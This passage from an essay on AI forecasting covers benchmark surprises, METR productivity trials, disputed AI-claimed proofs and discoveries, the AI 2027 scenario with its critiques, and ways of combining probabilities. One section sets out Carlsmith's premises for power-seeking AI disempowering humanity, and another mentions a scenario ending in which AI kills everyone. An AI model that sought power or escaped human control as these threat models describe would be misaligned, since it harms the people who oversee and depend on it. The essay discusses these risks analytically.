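The same respondents made the opposite mistake on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions. Their median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 62%, and the result was 82%. Based on the few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI guesses there were two main reasons. Some respondents judged by how hard the tasks seemed instead of extrapolating existing trends. Many also expected companies to withhold high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

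The second reason was sensible for a single company, but the question was about the best score anyone would report. If three companies could each reach a high score and each independently had a 50% chance of withholding it, the chance that all three would do so was 12.5%. That should extend the lower end of a forecast interval but hardly change the median. To lower the median much, a respondent would have had to think there was about a 50% chance that every company would withhold its score, which could be reasonable if the companies tend to copy one another.

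The third problem, which AI Digest disclosed, was that the survey gave respondents an outdated starting point. It told them that the best score was 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had expected the same rise on the logit scale from 45%, their median would have been about 71%. The outdated figure could therefore explain nearly half of the miss. This error came from missing an independent test that already existed, and a forecaster can fix that more easily than a wrong guess about what companies will disclose.

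### Scores and usefulness

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) is a randomised trial of how much AI helps people at work. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects they already knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools, then compared how long the two groups of tasks took.

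For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the predictions and results were equivalent to:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 |
| Programmers' prediction before the trial | 76 |
| Programmers' own estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

In METR's 2025 randomized trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. A forecaster should therefore give little weight to testimonials about time saved. If people report a speed-up of about 20% whether or not they got one, the likelihood ratio of such a report is close to 1.

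In a follow-up study of 18 tasks from two software projects, METR found that an AI agent's code passed the automated tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to use as it stood, because of problems such as missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. This is one reason scores can mislead, since a benchmark that checks only whether code passes the tests would have counted all of these as successes.

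The 19% slowdown soon became outdated. In the newer experiment behind METR's uplift estimates of 1.04 to 1.2, published in February 2026, programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. The intervals for both estimates included zero effect. METR thinks both probably understate the time saved, partly because participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Citing the 19% slowdown as evidence about the tools of late 2026 underestimates them, just as treating the high benchmark scores of early 2025 as proof of a speed-up overestimated the tools of that time.

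### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Claims of scientific breakthroughs raise another difficulty, because outsiders may need months to check them. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question is whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI reports that about 10,000 agents working together found an example of such a flow in 88 hours, in which a smooth external force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step of a proof.

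The Next Web reported that OpenAI had described the result on a press call but had not yet published the proof, so people who heard about it then could not check it. Once OpenAI released a paper and the Lean code, anyone could run the check. If the code runs without gaps, the statement it proves is true, whether a person or a machine wrote it. People still have to confirm that this statement matches the problem mathematicians wanted to solve, as Quanta Magazine notes in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told the magazine he was thrilled that it had been solved.

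Checking the 166-page paper itself has taken longer. The physicist Gregory Eyink said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had completely verified it yet. In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean code doesn't follow the written proof. In one lemma, for example, the written proof bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest result in the code needs m + 5 and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound by a different argument.

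The researchers also give a simple example of why this matters. They wrote a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, using the wrong factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate this argument into Lean, it produced a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), even though the argument it was supposed to verify was wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. According to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the code solves the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. By the end of October, the theorem was therefore much better supported than the paper.

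A forecaster doesn't have to choose between believing such an announcement and ignoring it. She can average the forecasts she would make in each case:

new probability = c × (forecast if the claim is true) + (1 − c) × (forecast if it is false)

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% probability before hearing an announcement. She would move to 50% if the announcement's claim were true and stay at 30% if it were false. If, after hearing the announcement, she thinks the claim is 95% likely to be true, she should move to 49% immediately. If she thinks it is 60% likely, she should move to 42%, then up to 50% or back to 30% when outsiders establish whether the claim is true.

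The right value of c depends on which claim bears on her milestone. If the milestone is that AI can prove a famous open conjecture, she should update almost all the way, because the Lean check and the reactions of outside mathematicians leave little doubt about the theorem. Waiting for official recognition would be far too cautious. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require publication in a qualifying outlet and then a wait of at least two years, and OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. If the milestone is that AI can write long mathematical papers that people can trust, the mismatch between the paper and the code is a good reason to update less.

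The result is weaker evidence that AI can do mathematical research without people. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and suggested that different groups of agents look for a proof or a disproof. After the agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved more of them to Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas between groups. The solution also relied heavily on years of work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine. An OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars, so the result is little evidence of what an ordinary customer can do.

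There is also a dispute about whether the agents benefited from other people's unpublished work. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been using OpenAI's models, among others, on closely related problems. Buckmaster appears to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have had access to that work. OpenAI denies that they saw it or used specific user data, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Even if this happened, it could explain only part of the result, because the two mathematicians had not solved the full Navier–Stokes problem.

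Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November, a committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the company's next major claim, a partial solution of the Yang–Mills problem in theoretical physics. They checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem, and they published the code. But they don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had still not released. This supports a large update on whether the theorem is true, but almost none on whether AI can explain its mathematics to people.

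### Anthropic's enzyme discovery

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so outsiders need much longer to check a claimed discovery. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. About 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching a huge DNA database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) describes a family of these enzymes in very large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene is next to a gene for a partner protein and a long series of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long.

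Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company suspected it had found a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell. But Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's researchers had not yet determined what the biological system does, and no peer-reviewed journal had published the work. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary and said they don't demonstrate gene editing.

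Within days, the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre said his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. His team at the University of Copenhagen had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In an interview that the Turkish newspaper Sabah published on 16 October, *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), Mestre said Claude also had access to project files on his Google Drive and to messages on Slack. He said he couldn't tell whether Claude had drawn on his work, but he seriously questioned whether the result was an autonomous discovery. He also pointed out that Anthropic had told the agents which kind of enzyme to look for and given them data that experts had already processed.

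Yoon and colleagues have some evidence to the contrary. Records of the agents' work show that Claude noticed the unusual repeats while examining the DNA sequences directly. This explains how the agent found the pattern in that session, but it doesn't rule out that earlier exposure to Mestre's research had made the model more likely to look for it.

Mestre's account of the dispute makes it more likely that the enzyme family is real, because his team found the same genes in the same viruses. But if Claude learned about the genes from his files, the two findings are not independent, and counting both would overstate the evidence. His account also makes it less likely that Claude discovered the system on its own. Neither side's evidence shows that the system can edit genes.

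Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will make an important biological discovery on its own by 2030, and would raise this to 50% if the enzyme system turned out to be an early sign of that ability. She thinks there is a 60% chance that Claude's finding didn't depend on Mestre's work and a 25% chance that the system proves important. If these are independent, there is a 15% chance that both are true, so she should move only from 30% to 33% for now. Laboratory experiments on what the enzyme does, or an outside audit of whether Mestre's data reached the model, could justify a larger update.

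## Using scenarios without becoming overconfident

Each paper, product release or trend line bears on only one part of the future. A scenario combines them into a story that runs from the present to the milestone, with dates, actors and causes. Writing one can expose a missing step that a date alone would hide. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, explains that he and his colleagues wrote AI 2027 because they knew of no good scenario that tried to play events all the way through. But a detailed story tends to feel more probable than it is, even to professional forecasters.

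### The conjunction fallacy

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often judge otherwise, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, a bright and outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. They then chose which of two statements was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

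The two psychologists also tested 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion, more than three times as high. Similarly, the mean was 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same fall with a sharp rise in oil prices.

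Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* rules out the excuse that the first group took "suspension" to mean a suspension without an invasion, because each group saw only one of the statements. A better defence is that the invasion gave the second group a reason for a suspension that the first group hadn't thought of. If so, the first estimate may have been too low, rather than the second too high. A story can therefore improve a forecast by revealing an overlooked route to an event. But the forecaster should then raise her probability for the event in general, and give the detailed version a lower one.

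The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when people think in frequencies. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* reviews the long dispute over this. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found some evidence for the effect. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group a higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% did. A forecaster can use this method by imagining 100 possible futures and counting those in which every part of the scenario happens.

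In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock described a related problem with entire scenarios. He asked specialists on Canada and Japan for the probabilities of several possible futures, and had them work through stories of how each could come about. The stories inflated the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures, so the totals came to well over 100%. The open-minded experts, who were usually his better forecasters, were the most prone to this because they could easily imagine how things might turn out differently.

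Suppose an expert forecasting a country's future gives 60% to continuity, 25% to gradual change and 15% to break-up. After imagining each in detail, she says 60%, 40% and 30%. These add up to 130%, so she knows something is wrong. Dividing each by 1.3 brings the total back to 100% but leaves break-up at 23%, well above her original estimate. Someone who writes only one scenario gets no such warning, because there is no total to check.

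### Multiplying the steps

If a milestone requires five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given that the earlier ones did, the chance of all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

A reader who finds every step of a scenario convincing may still have good reason to bet two to one against the ending. If a scenario has five steps, and each is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all five happen is about 33%. Small changes in the probability of each step change this result a lot. At 90% per step it is 59%, and at 70% it is 17%.

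The calculation requires the probability of each step given that the earlier ones happened. If the 80% figures were estimated without considering the other steps, the chance of all five could be anything from 0% to 80%. It is 80% if the same advance would bring about every step, and 0% if exactly one step fails in every possible future.

Most details in a scenario aren't necessary for the milestone to happen. A scenario may describe a particular company stealing a particular model in a particular month. That detail can be almost certainly wrong while the milestone remains likely. Multiplying the probabilities of all the details gives the probability that the entire scenario is correct, which few people need to know.

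### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls the opposite error the multiple-stage fallacy. A person lists many stages that an outcome supposedly requires, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them, and gets a tiny number. His example is Nate Silver's August 2015 article, which listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's overall chance came to about 2%, and he won the nomination.

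One surprising result doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but Yudkowsky identifies three ways such reasoning goes wrong: people don't update enough on the assumption that the earlier stages succeeded, are reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100%, and overlook routes that skip some stages. A candidate who has survived early scrutiny and won the first primaries, for example, is stronger than he looked in August. If Trump's chances at the six stages had been 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, the product would have been 14%, seven times Silver's figure.

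The same dispute arose over a well-known estimate of the danger from AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He divided the outcome into six premises, each conditional on those before it. The last column shows what happens if his doubt about every premise is cut in half:

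| Premise | Carlsmith | With half the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build advanced AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% | 82.5% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build | 40% | 70% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 82.5% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 70% |
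| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 97.5% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **29%** |

No change exceeds 30 percentage points, but together they make the result nearly six times as high. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, reviewed the report and objected that its form encourages the multiple-stage fallacy. His much higher probabilities for the premises implied a risk above 77%. Soares also disagreed with Carlsmith about substance, including how hard it is to make such systems safe, so the form of the argument can't explain the whole gap between their estimates. Carlsmith had already discussed the danger of hedging on too many premises. In 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

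Splitting a forecast into premises is still useful because it shows where two people disagree. If Carlsmith and Soares had published only their final estimates of 5% and 77%, readers couldn't have told which premises they disagreed about. A forecaster can also test for bias by listing what would have to go right for the outcome not to happen. For example, if the steps to disaster imply a 5% chance of disaster and the steps to safety imply a 10% chance of safety, at least one estimate is badly wrong, because the two should add up to 100%.

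### AI 2027 and its most likely year

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, the most widely read AI scenario so far. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as its models take over coding and then AI research. By the end of 2027 the models are superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human. The story has two endings, and in one of them AI kills everyone.

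The year in *AI 2027* was the one that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, considered the single most likely (his modal year), though many readers took it as the date the team expected. By publication, his median, the date by which he thought the event had a 50% chance of happening, had moved from 2027 to 2028. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept the earlier year partly because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that fast.

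The most likely path to a milestone is usually faster than the median because delays can be much longer than time savings. Suppose a milestone requires three consecutive stages with independent durations. Each stage has a 50% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking four. The most likely path is three one-year stages, but its probability is only 12.5%. The most likely total is four years, with a probability of 22.5%, because any one of the three stages could be the one that takes two years. The median is six years, so a writer who picks the most likely duration for every stage will describe the milestone arriving in half her median time.

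Newspapers confused the two kinds of date in January 2026, after the project had published a new model in December. The Guardian, for example, reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that several newspapers had compared the old modal year with new medians, or with output from the model. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a considerable delay but a shorter one than the headlines implied. He partly reversed it in the first months of 2026, when his median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

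### The criticism of the timelines model

The project supported the scenario with a model that forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task done by the best engineers at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025 titotal, who later criticised the LEAP survey and is a computational physicist, examined its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. titotal's main objections were:

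- **The curve.** In about 40% of the model's simulations, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, however short it was at the start. When a Reddit user changed the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.
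- **The fit to the past.** With only 11 data points, very different curves fit equally well. titotal drew two with three adjustable numbers each. One reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reaches a few months.
- **Running it backwards.** The model implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022 because of AI's help with research. One of the model's own authors had estimated a speed-up of 3% to 30%.
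- **An unused calculation.** The write-up fitted a curve to scores on METR's RE-Bench. The simulations instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement.
- **The graph.** The authors had shared a graph of the scenario's expected time horizons that the model had not produced.

AI Futures Project accepted several of these points and paid titotal $500. Its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* attributes the poor backward fit largely to a bug in the code, which alone had made the median nine months too early. Correcting everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's settings and the simpler of the model's two methods. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

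They kept the accelerating curve. Lifland now thinks the model should have given it more weight, because AGI could complete tasks of any length. titotal doubts that an infinite horizon makes sense, and thinks the case for this particular curve is weak even if growth does speed up.

They also disagree about whether anyone should make such a model. titotal thinks precise yearly forecasts will only entrench overconfidence, and prefers plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters reply that people can't avoid assuming some date. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school has to act as if AGI is near or far, and refusing to name a probability often means quietly assuming it is far. They compare their work to a war game about Taiwan, which armies find useful although no real war would follow it exactly.

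Corrections that move a median by 27 months show that the original model could not justify much confidence in 2027 as the date. But the mistakes were not a reason to dismiss the scenario, because a 30% chance of such an upheaval within three years would still matter a great deal.

### How the authors graded the scenario

A detailed scenario has the advantage that readers can check its early parts before the milestone is due. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first year with what happened:

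| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

For each numerical prediction, the authors estimated how fast actual progress was compared with the scenario. Overall, they put it at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Most of the descriptive predictions were on track, including that coding agents would be useful but unreliable and that few people would use personal assistants.

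The pace can be turned into a date by stretching the calendar:

new date = publication date + (months until the event in the scenario ÷ pace)

In the scenario, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of the pace, these become 32 and 51 months, so the rise would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing and staff, which moved the rise to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Scaling the dates by the 65% pace is valid only if every later stage is delayed in the same proportion, which a single year of results can't establish.

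In August 2026 the project graded the scenario again and estimated that actual progress was at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of recent AI progress. It gave the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, whereas Anthropic's was actually around $65 billion. The largest numerical miss was the public's attention to AI, which had grown much less than predicted. In the scenario's middle months, China merges its leading AI projects into a national effort, which had also not happened.

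The authors graded their own predictions, and the results depend on how they did the grading. In the first grading, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75% and taking their median gave 84%. The authors preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing. Progress on time horizons was 66% of the scenario's pace when compared with the faulty graph, but 104% when compared with a typical run of the original model. For the second grading, they dropped the older benchmark and computing predictions, so the rise from 65% to 70–90% partly reflects a different set of questions. To their credit, they published their individual gradings and did not use the most flattering figure as the headline in the first round.

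Even if all of AI 2027's predictions for 2025 had come true, that would be only weak evidence for superintelligence in 2027, because many slower futures begin the same way. Kokotajlo and Lifland both worked on the scenario and saw the same results, but in January 2026 their median dates for AGI were four years apart, at December 2030 and January 2035 respectively.

### *What 2026 Looks Like*

Readers took *AI 2027* seriously partly because Kokotajlo had forecast well before. In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the near future. *AI 2027* credits that story with anticipating $100 million training runs, broad controls on chip exports, models that reason step by step, and the use of more computing on each answer. It also acknowledges that the story got many things wrong.

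Kokotajlo predicted some developments too late and others too early. He expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already playing at a high human level in November 2022. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate political territories by 2026, which has not happened on anything like that scale.

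The story is good evidence that a careful writer can foresee the general direction of AI five years ahead. It is weaker evidence that scenarios are reliable, because people remember the one that succeeded and forget others from the same period. Kokotajlo also didn't attach probabilities to its events, so nobody can use them to check his calibration. His median for AGI when he wrote the story was 2029, and that forecast is still open.

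### Confident claims by public figures

Most public predictions are much shorter than scenarios but can be just as overconfident. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. American hospitals still employ many radiologists. In 2025 radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places, according to an article by Deena Mousa in Works in Progress. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only that AI would read the images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

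Dario Amodei's best-known missed forecast came in March 2025, when he said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't specify whose code, or whether discarded drafts counted. In October 2025, after the first deadline, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concluded that, on a straightforward reading, the 90% prediction had not come true even within Anthropic. Todd finds that events AI company leaders expected in six months have typically taken six to 18 months, so such claims were wrong mainly about timing.

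The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus erred in the other direction. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted rapid progress by AI in mathematics, and Todd quotes Marcus as calling the forecast "pure fantasy". A year later, before the Navier–Stokes proof, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem open since 1939, and mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). Marcus had already begun to acknowledge the progress. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, Marcus (2026) called an earlier OpenAI result on a geometry problem "clearly impressive", but urged readers to check the details.

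Others shared Marcus's doubts. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd himself had given it only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. But calling it "pure fantasy" implies a probability near zero, which is a more confident forecast than 7%.

These three cases show that eminence and inside knowledge are poor substitutes for a stated probability. Hinton helped invent the technology he was describing, and Amodei runs one of the companies building it. The cases can't show whether enthusiasts or sceptics are wrong more often, since people retell famous mistakes because they are embarrassing.

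### How to use a scenario

The AI Futures Project recommends writing a detailed trajectory, waiting, comparing it with events, and adjusting the forecast to the observed pace. This works best if the forecaster draws dated predictions from the scenario in advance. *AI 2027* includes several for 2026: the leading company earns $55 billion a year and is worth $2.5 trillion, and by the end of the year AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast. In a typical run of the accompanying model, the 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks by then.

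Forecasters can do the same with somebody else's claim. Redwood Research took Anthropic's prediction that extremely powerful AI could arrive by early 2027 and listed abilities it would imply, including automating the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI systems obviously lack all of these abilities at the start of July 2027, the prediction was wrong.

A sign is only useful if other plausible stories predict something different, so the forecaster should also write a rival scenario in as much detail as the first. *AI 2027* invited rival scenarios and offered to pay for good ones. titotal responded with *Slopworld*, a story about mediocre AI that titotal doesn't present as a forecast.

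Suppose a forecaster gives a fast scenario a 25% chance and a slow one 75%. If she expects high revenue with 90% probability in the fast scenario and 70% in the slow one, seeing it would raise her probability of the fast scenario only to 30%. An 80% time horizon of a full working week by the end of 2026 would be a better test if she gives it a 60% chance in the fast scenario and 5% in the slow one. Reaching that horizon would raise her probability of the fast scenario from 25% to 80%, and missing it would lower that probability to 12%. Todd's forecast for the same date was about six hours, which he considers on track.

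Finally, the forecaster should set the probability of the milestone separately, starting from base rates and trends. She should change that number only if she learned something from the scenario. If she began at 20% and the scenario revealed a new route with a 10% chance of working if the others fail, she should move to 28%. If it only made a familiar route more vivid, she should stay at 20%.

Lifland did something similar in April 2025. The two versions of the project's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030, because he allowed for errors in the model and factors it left out. A few months later, after the corrections, the simpler version's median was November 2029.

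## Deciding how confident a stated probability should be

A forecaster who uses several methods usually gets a different probability from each for the same milestone. Suppose her base rate gives 12%, her trend model 70%, and a panel of experts 25%. She has to combine these into one number and decide how close to 0% or 100% that number can be, given the evidence.

### Combining several methods

She trusts the trend model most, so she gives it a weight of 0.5, the panel 0.3 and the base rate 0.2. The simplest way to combine them is linear pooling, which averages the probabilities:

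0.2 × 12% + 0.5 × 70% + 0.3 × 25% = 45%

The main alternative is logarithmic pooling, which averages the logarithms of the odds:

0.2 × ln(0.12/0.88) + 0.5 × ln(0.70/0.30) + 0.3 × ln(0.25/0.75) = −0.30

This corresponds to odds of 0.74, or a probability of 42%. The result here depends much more on the weights than on the pooling method. If she swapped the weights of the base rate and the trend model, linear pooling would give about 28% and logarithmic pooling about 24%.

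The two methods diverge when one of the probabilities is close to 0 or 100%. The table keeps her original weights and changes only the base rate:

| Base rate | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 45% | 42% |
| 1% | 43% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 22% |
| 0.001% | 43% | 10% |

A linear pool gives almost the same combined forecast whether an expert says 1% or 0.001%, although the second is a far stronger claim. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) argues that logarithmic pooling gives more weight to experts' low probabilities. This helps when an expert has good reasons, but it is dangerous when she is overconfident, because a single forecast of 0% would force the combined forecast to 0%.

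The right way to combine probabilities depends on how they relate to each other. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 90% chance if companies can keep expanding their computing and a 1% chance if they can't, and thinks both cases are equally likely, she should average the probabilities and say about 46%, because exactly one of the cases is true. Averaging the log odds would give 23%, which is a mistake. Averaging log odds is more natural when two people have different evidence about the same question. Evidence multiplies the odds, so it adds to their logarithm, and *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets logarithmic pooling as averaging the experts' evidence.

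When experts disagree, it may be that only one of them is right, or that each knows something. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who give 1% and 10%, and a listener who doesn't know which to trust. If she thinks one is right and the other is no guide at all, she should say 5.5%, the average of the two. If she thinks both know something, averaging their log odds gives 3.2%.

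In the best-known test of ways to combine forecasts, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) found that a formula based on log odds beat several common methods. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* used forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events. But 69 events is a small sample, and nobody has a comparable test for long-range AI milestones.

### Making a combined forecast more extreme

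Averages of many people's forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two explanations. If the best possible forecast is 99%, an individual's forecast can be too high by at most one point but too low by much more, so errors pull the average down. Forecasters also moderate their answers because they know they lack some information. If everyone says 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons could be more confident than any of them.

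The usual correction to an average of forecasts, called extremizing, multiplies its log odds by a number greater than 1. Baron and colleagues use a factor of 2.5 as an illustration, which turns 60% into 73%. They also found cases that needed a factor below 1, probably because the original forecasts were much too extreme. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* tested a more flexible method on several datasets, and the method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases.

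A forecaster who is combining her own three methods should usually not make the result more extreme. She already knows everything that went into them, and the panel has probably seen the same trend data as her model. It also isn't clear which direction counts as more extreme. With a factor of 1.5, moving the log-odds result away from 50% lowers it from 42% to 39%, while moving it away from the 12% base rate raises it to 63%.

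### Allowing for a wrong argument

A single persuasive argument can produce an extreme probability, but an argument that yields 99% justifies that figure only if it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this point for catastrophic risks, using the debate over whether the Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth. A forecaster can allow for a possible flaw as she would for an unconfirmed announcement, by averaging the forecasts she would make if the argument were sound and if it were flawed, weighted by how likely each case is.

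Suppose she thinks the argument has an 80% chance of being sound, and that the milestone would have a 30% chance if it isn't. She should then say

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 30% = 85%

Even if the argument implied that the milestone was certain, her doubts about the argument would limit her forecast to 86%. If she had the same doubts about an argument that a milestone is far off, and that argument yielded 1%, she should say about 7%. These doubts matter much less for moderate forecasts, since an argument that yields 40% would still support 38%.

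Ord and colleagues give an example in which nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that a report is flawed. The report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

"Probing the Improbable" suggests estimating the chance that an argument is sound by checking its theory, model and calculations separately. For a trend forecast, the theory might be that longer time horizons lead to the milestone, and the model might be a particular curve. If a forecaster gives the theory 95%, the model 88% assuming the theory is right, and the calculations 96%, the argument has about an 80% chance of being sound.

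The published error rates that Ord and colleagues collected suggest such doubts are reasonable. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. AI forecasts have had similar problems. A bug in the model behind *AI 2027* moved its median by nine months, and METR had to correct how it fitted its curves.

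A second argument can justify more confidence if it wouldn't fail for the same reasons as the first. Suppose a forecaster has two independent arguments, each with an 80% chance of being sound, and either one would support 99% if sound. The chance that both fail is 4%, so she can say 96%. Two trend lines fitted to METR's data would not be independent, because an error in the tests could undermine both.

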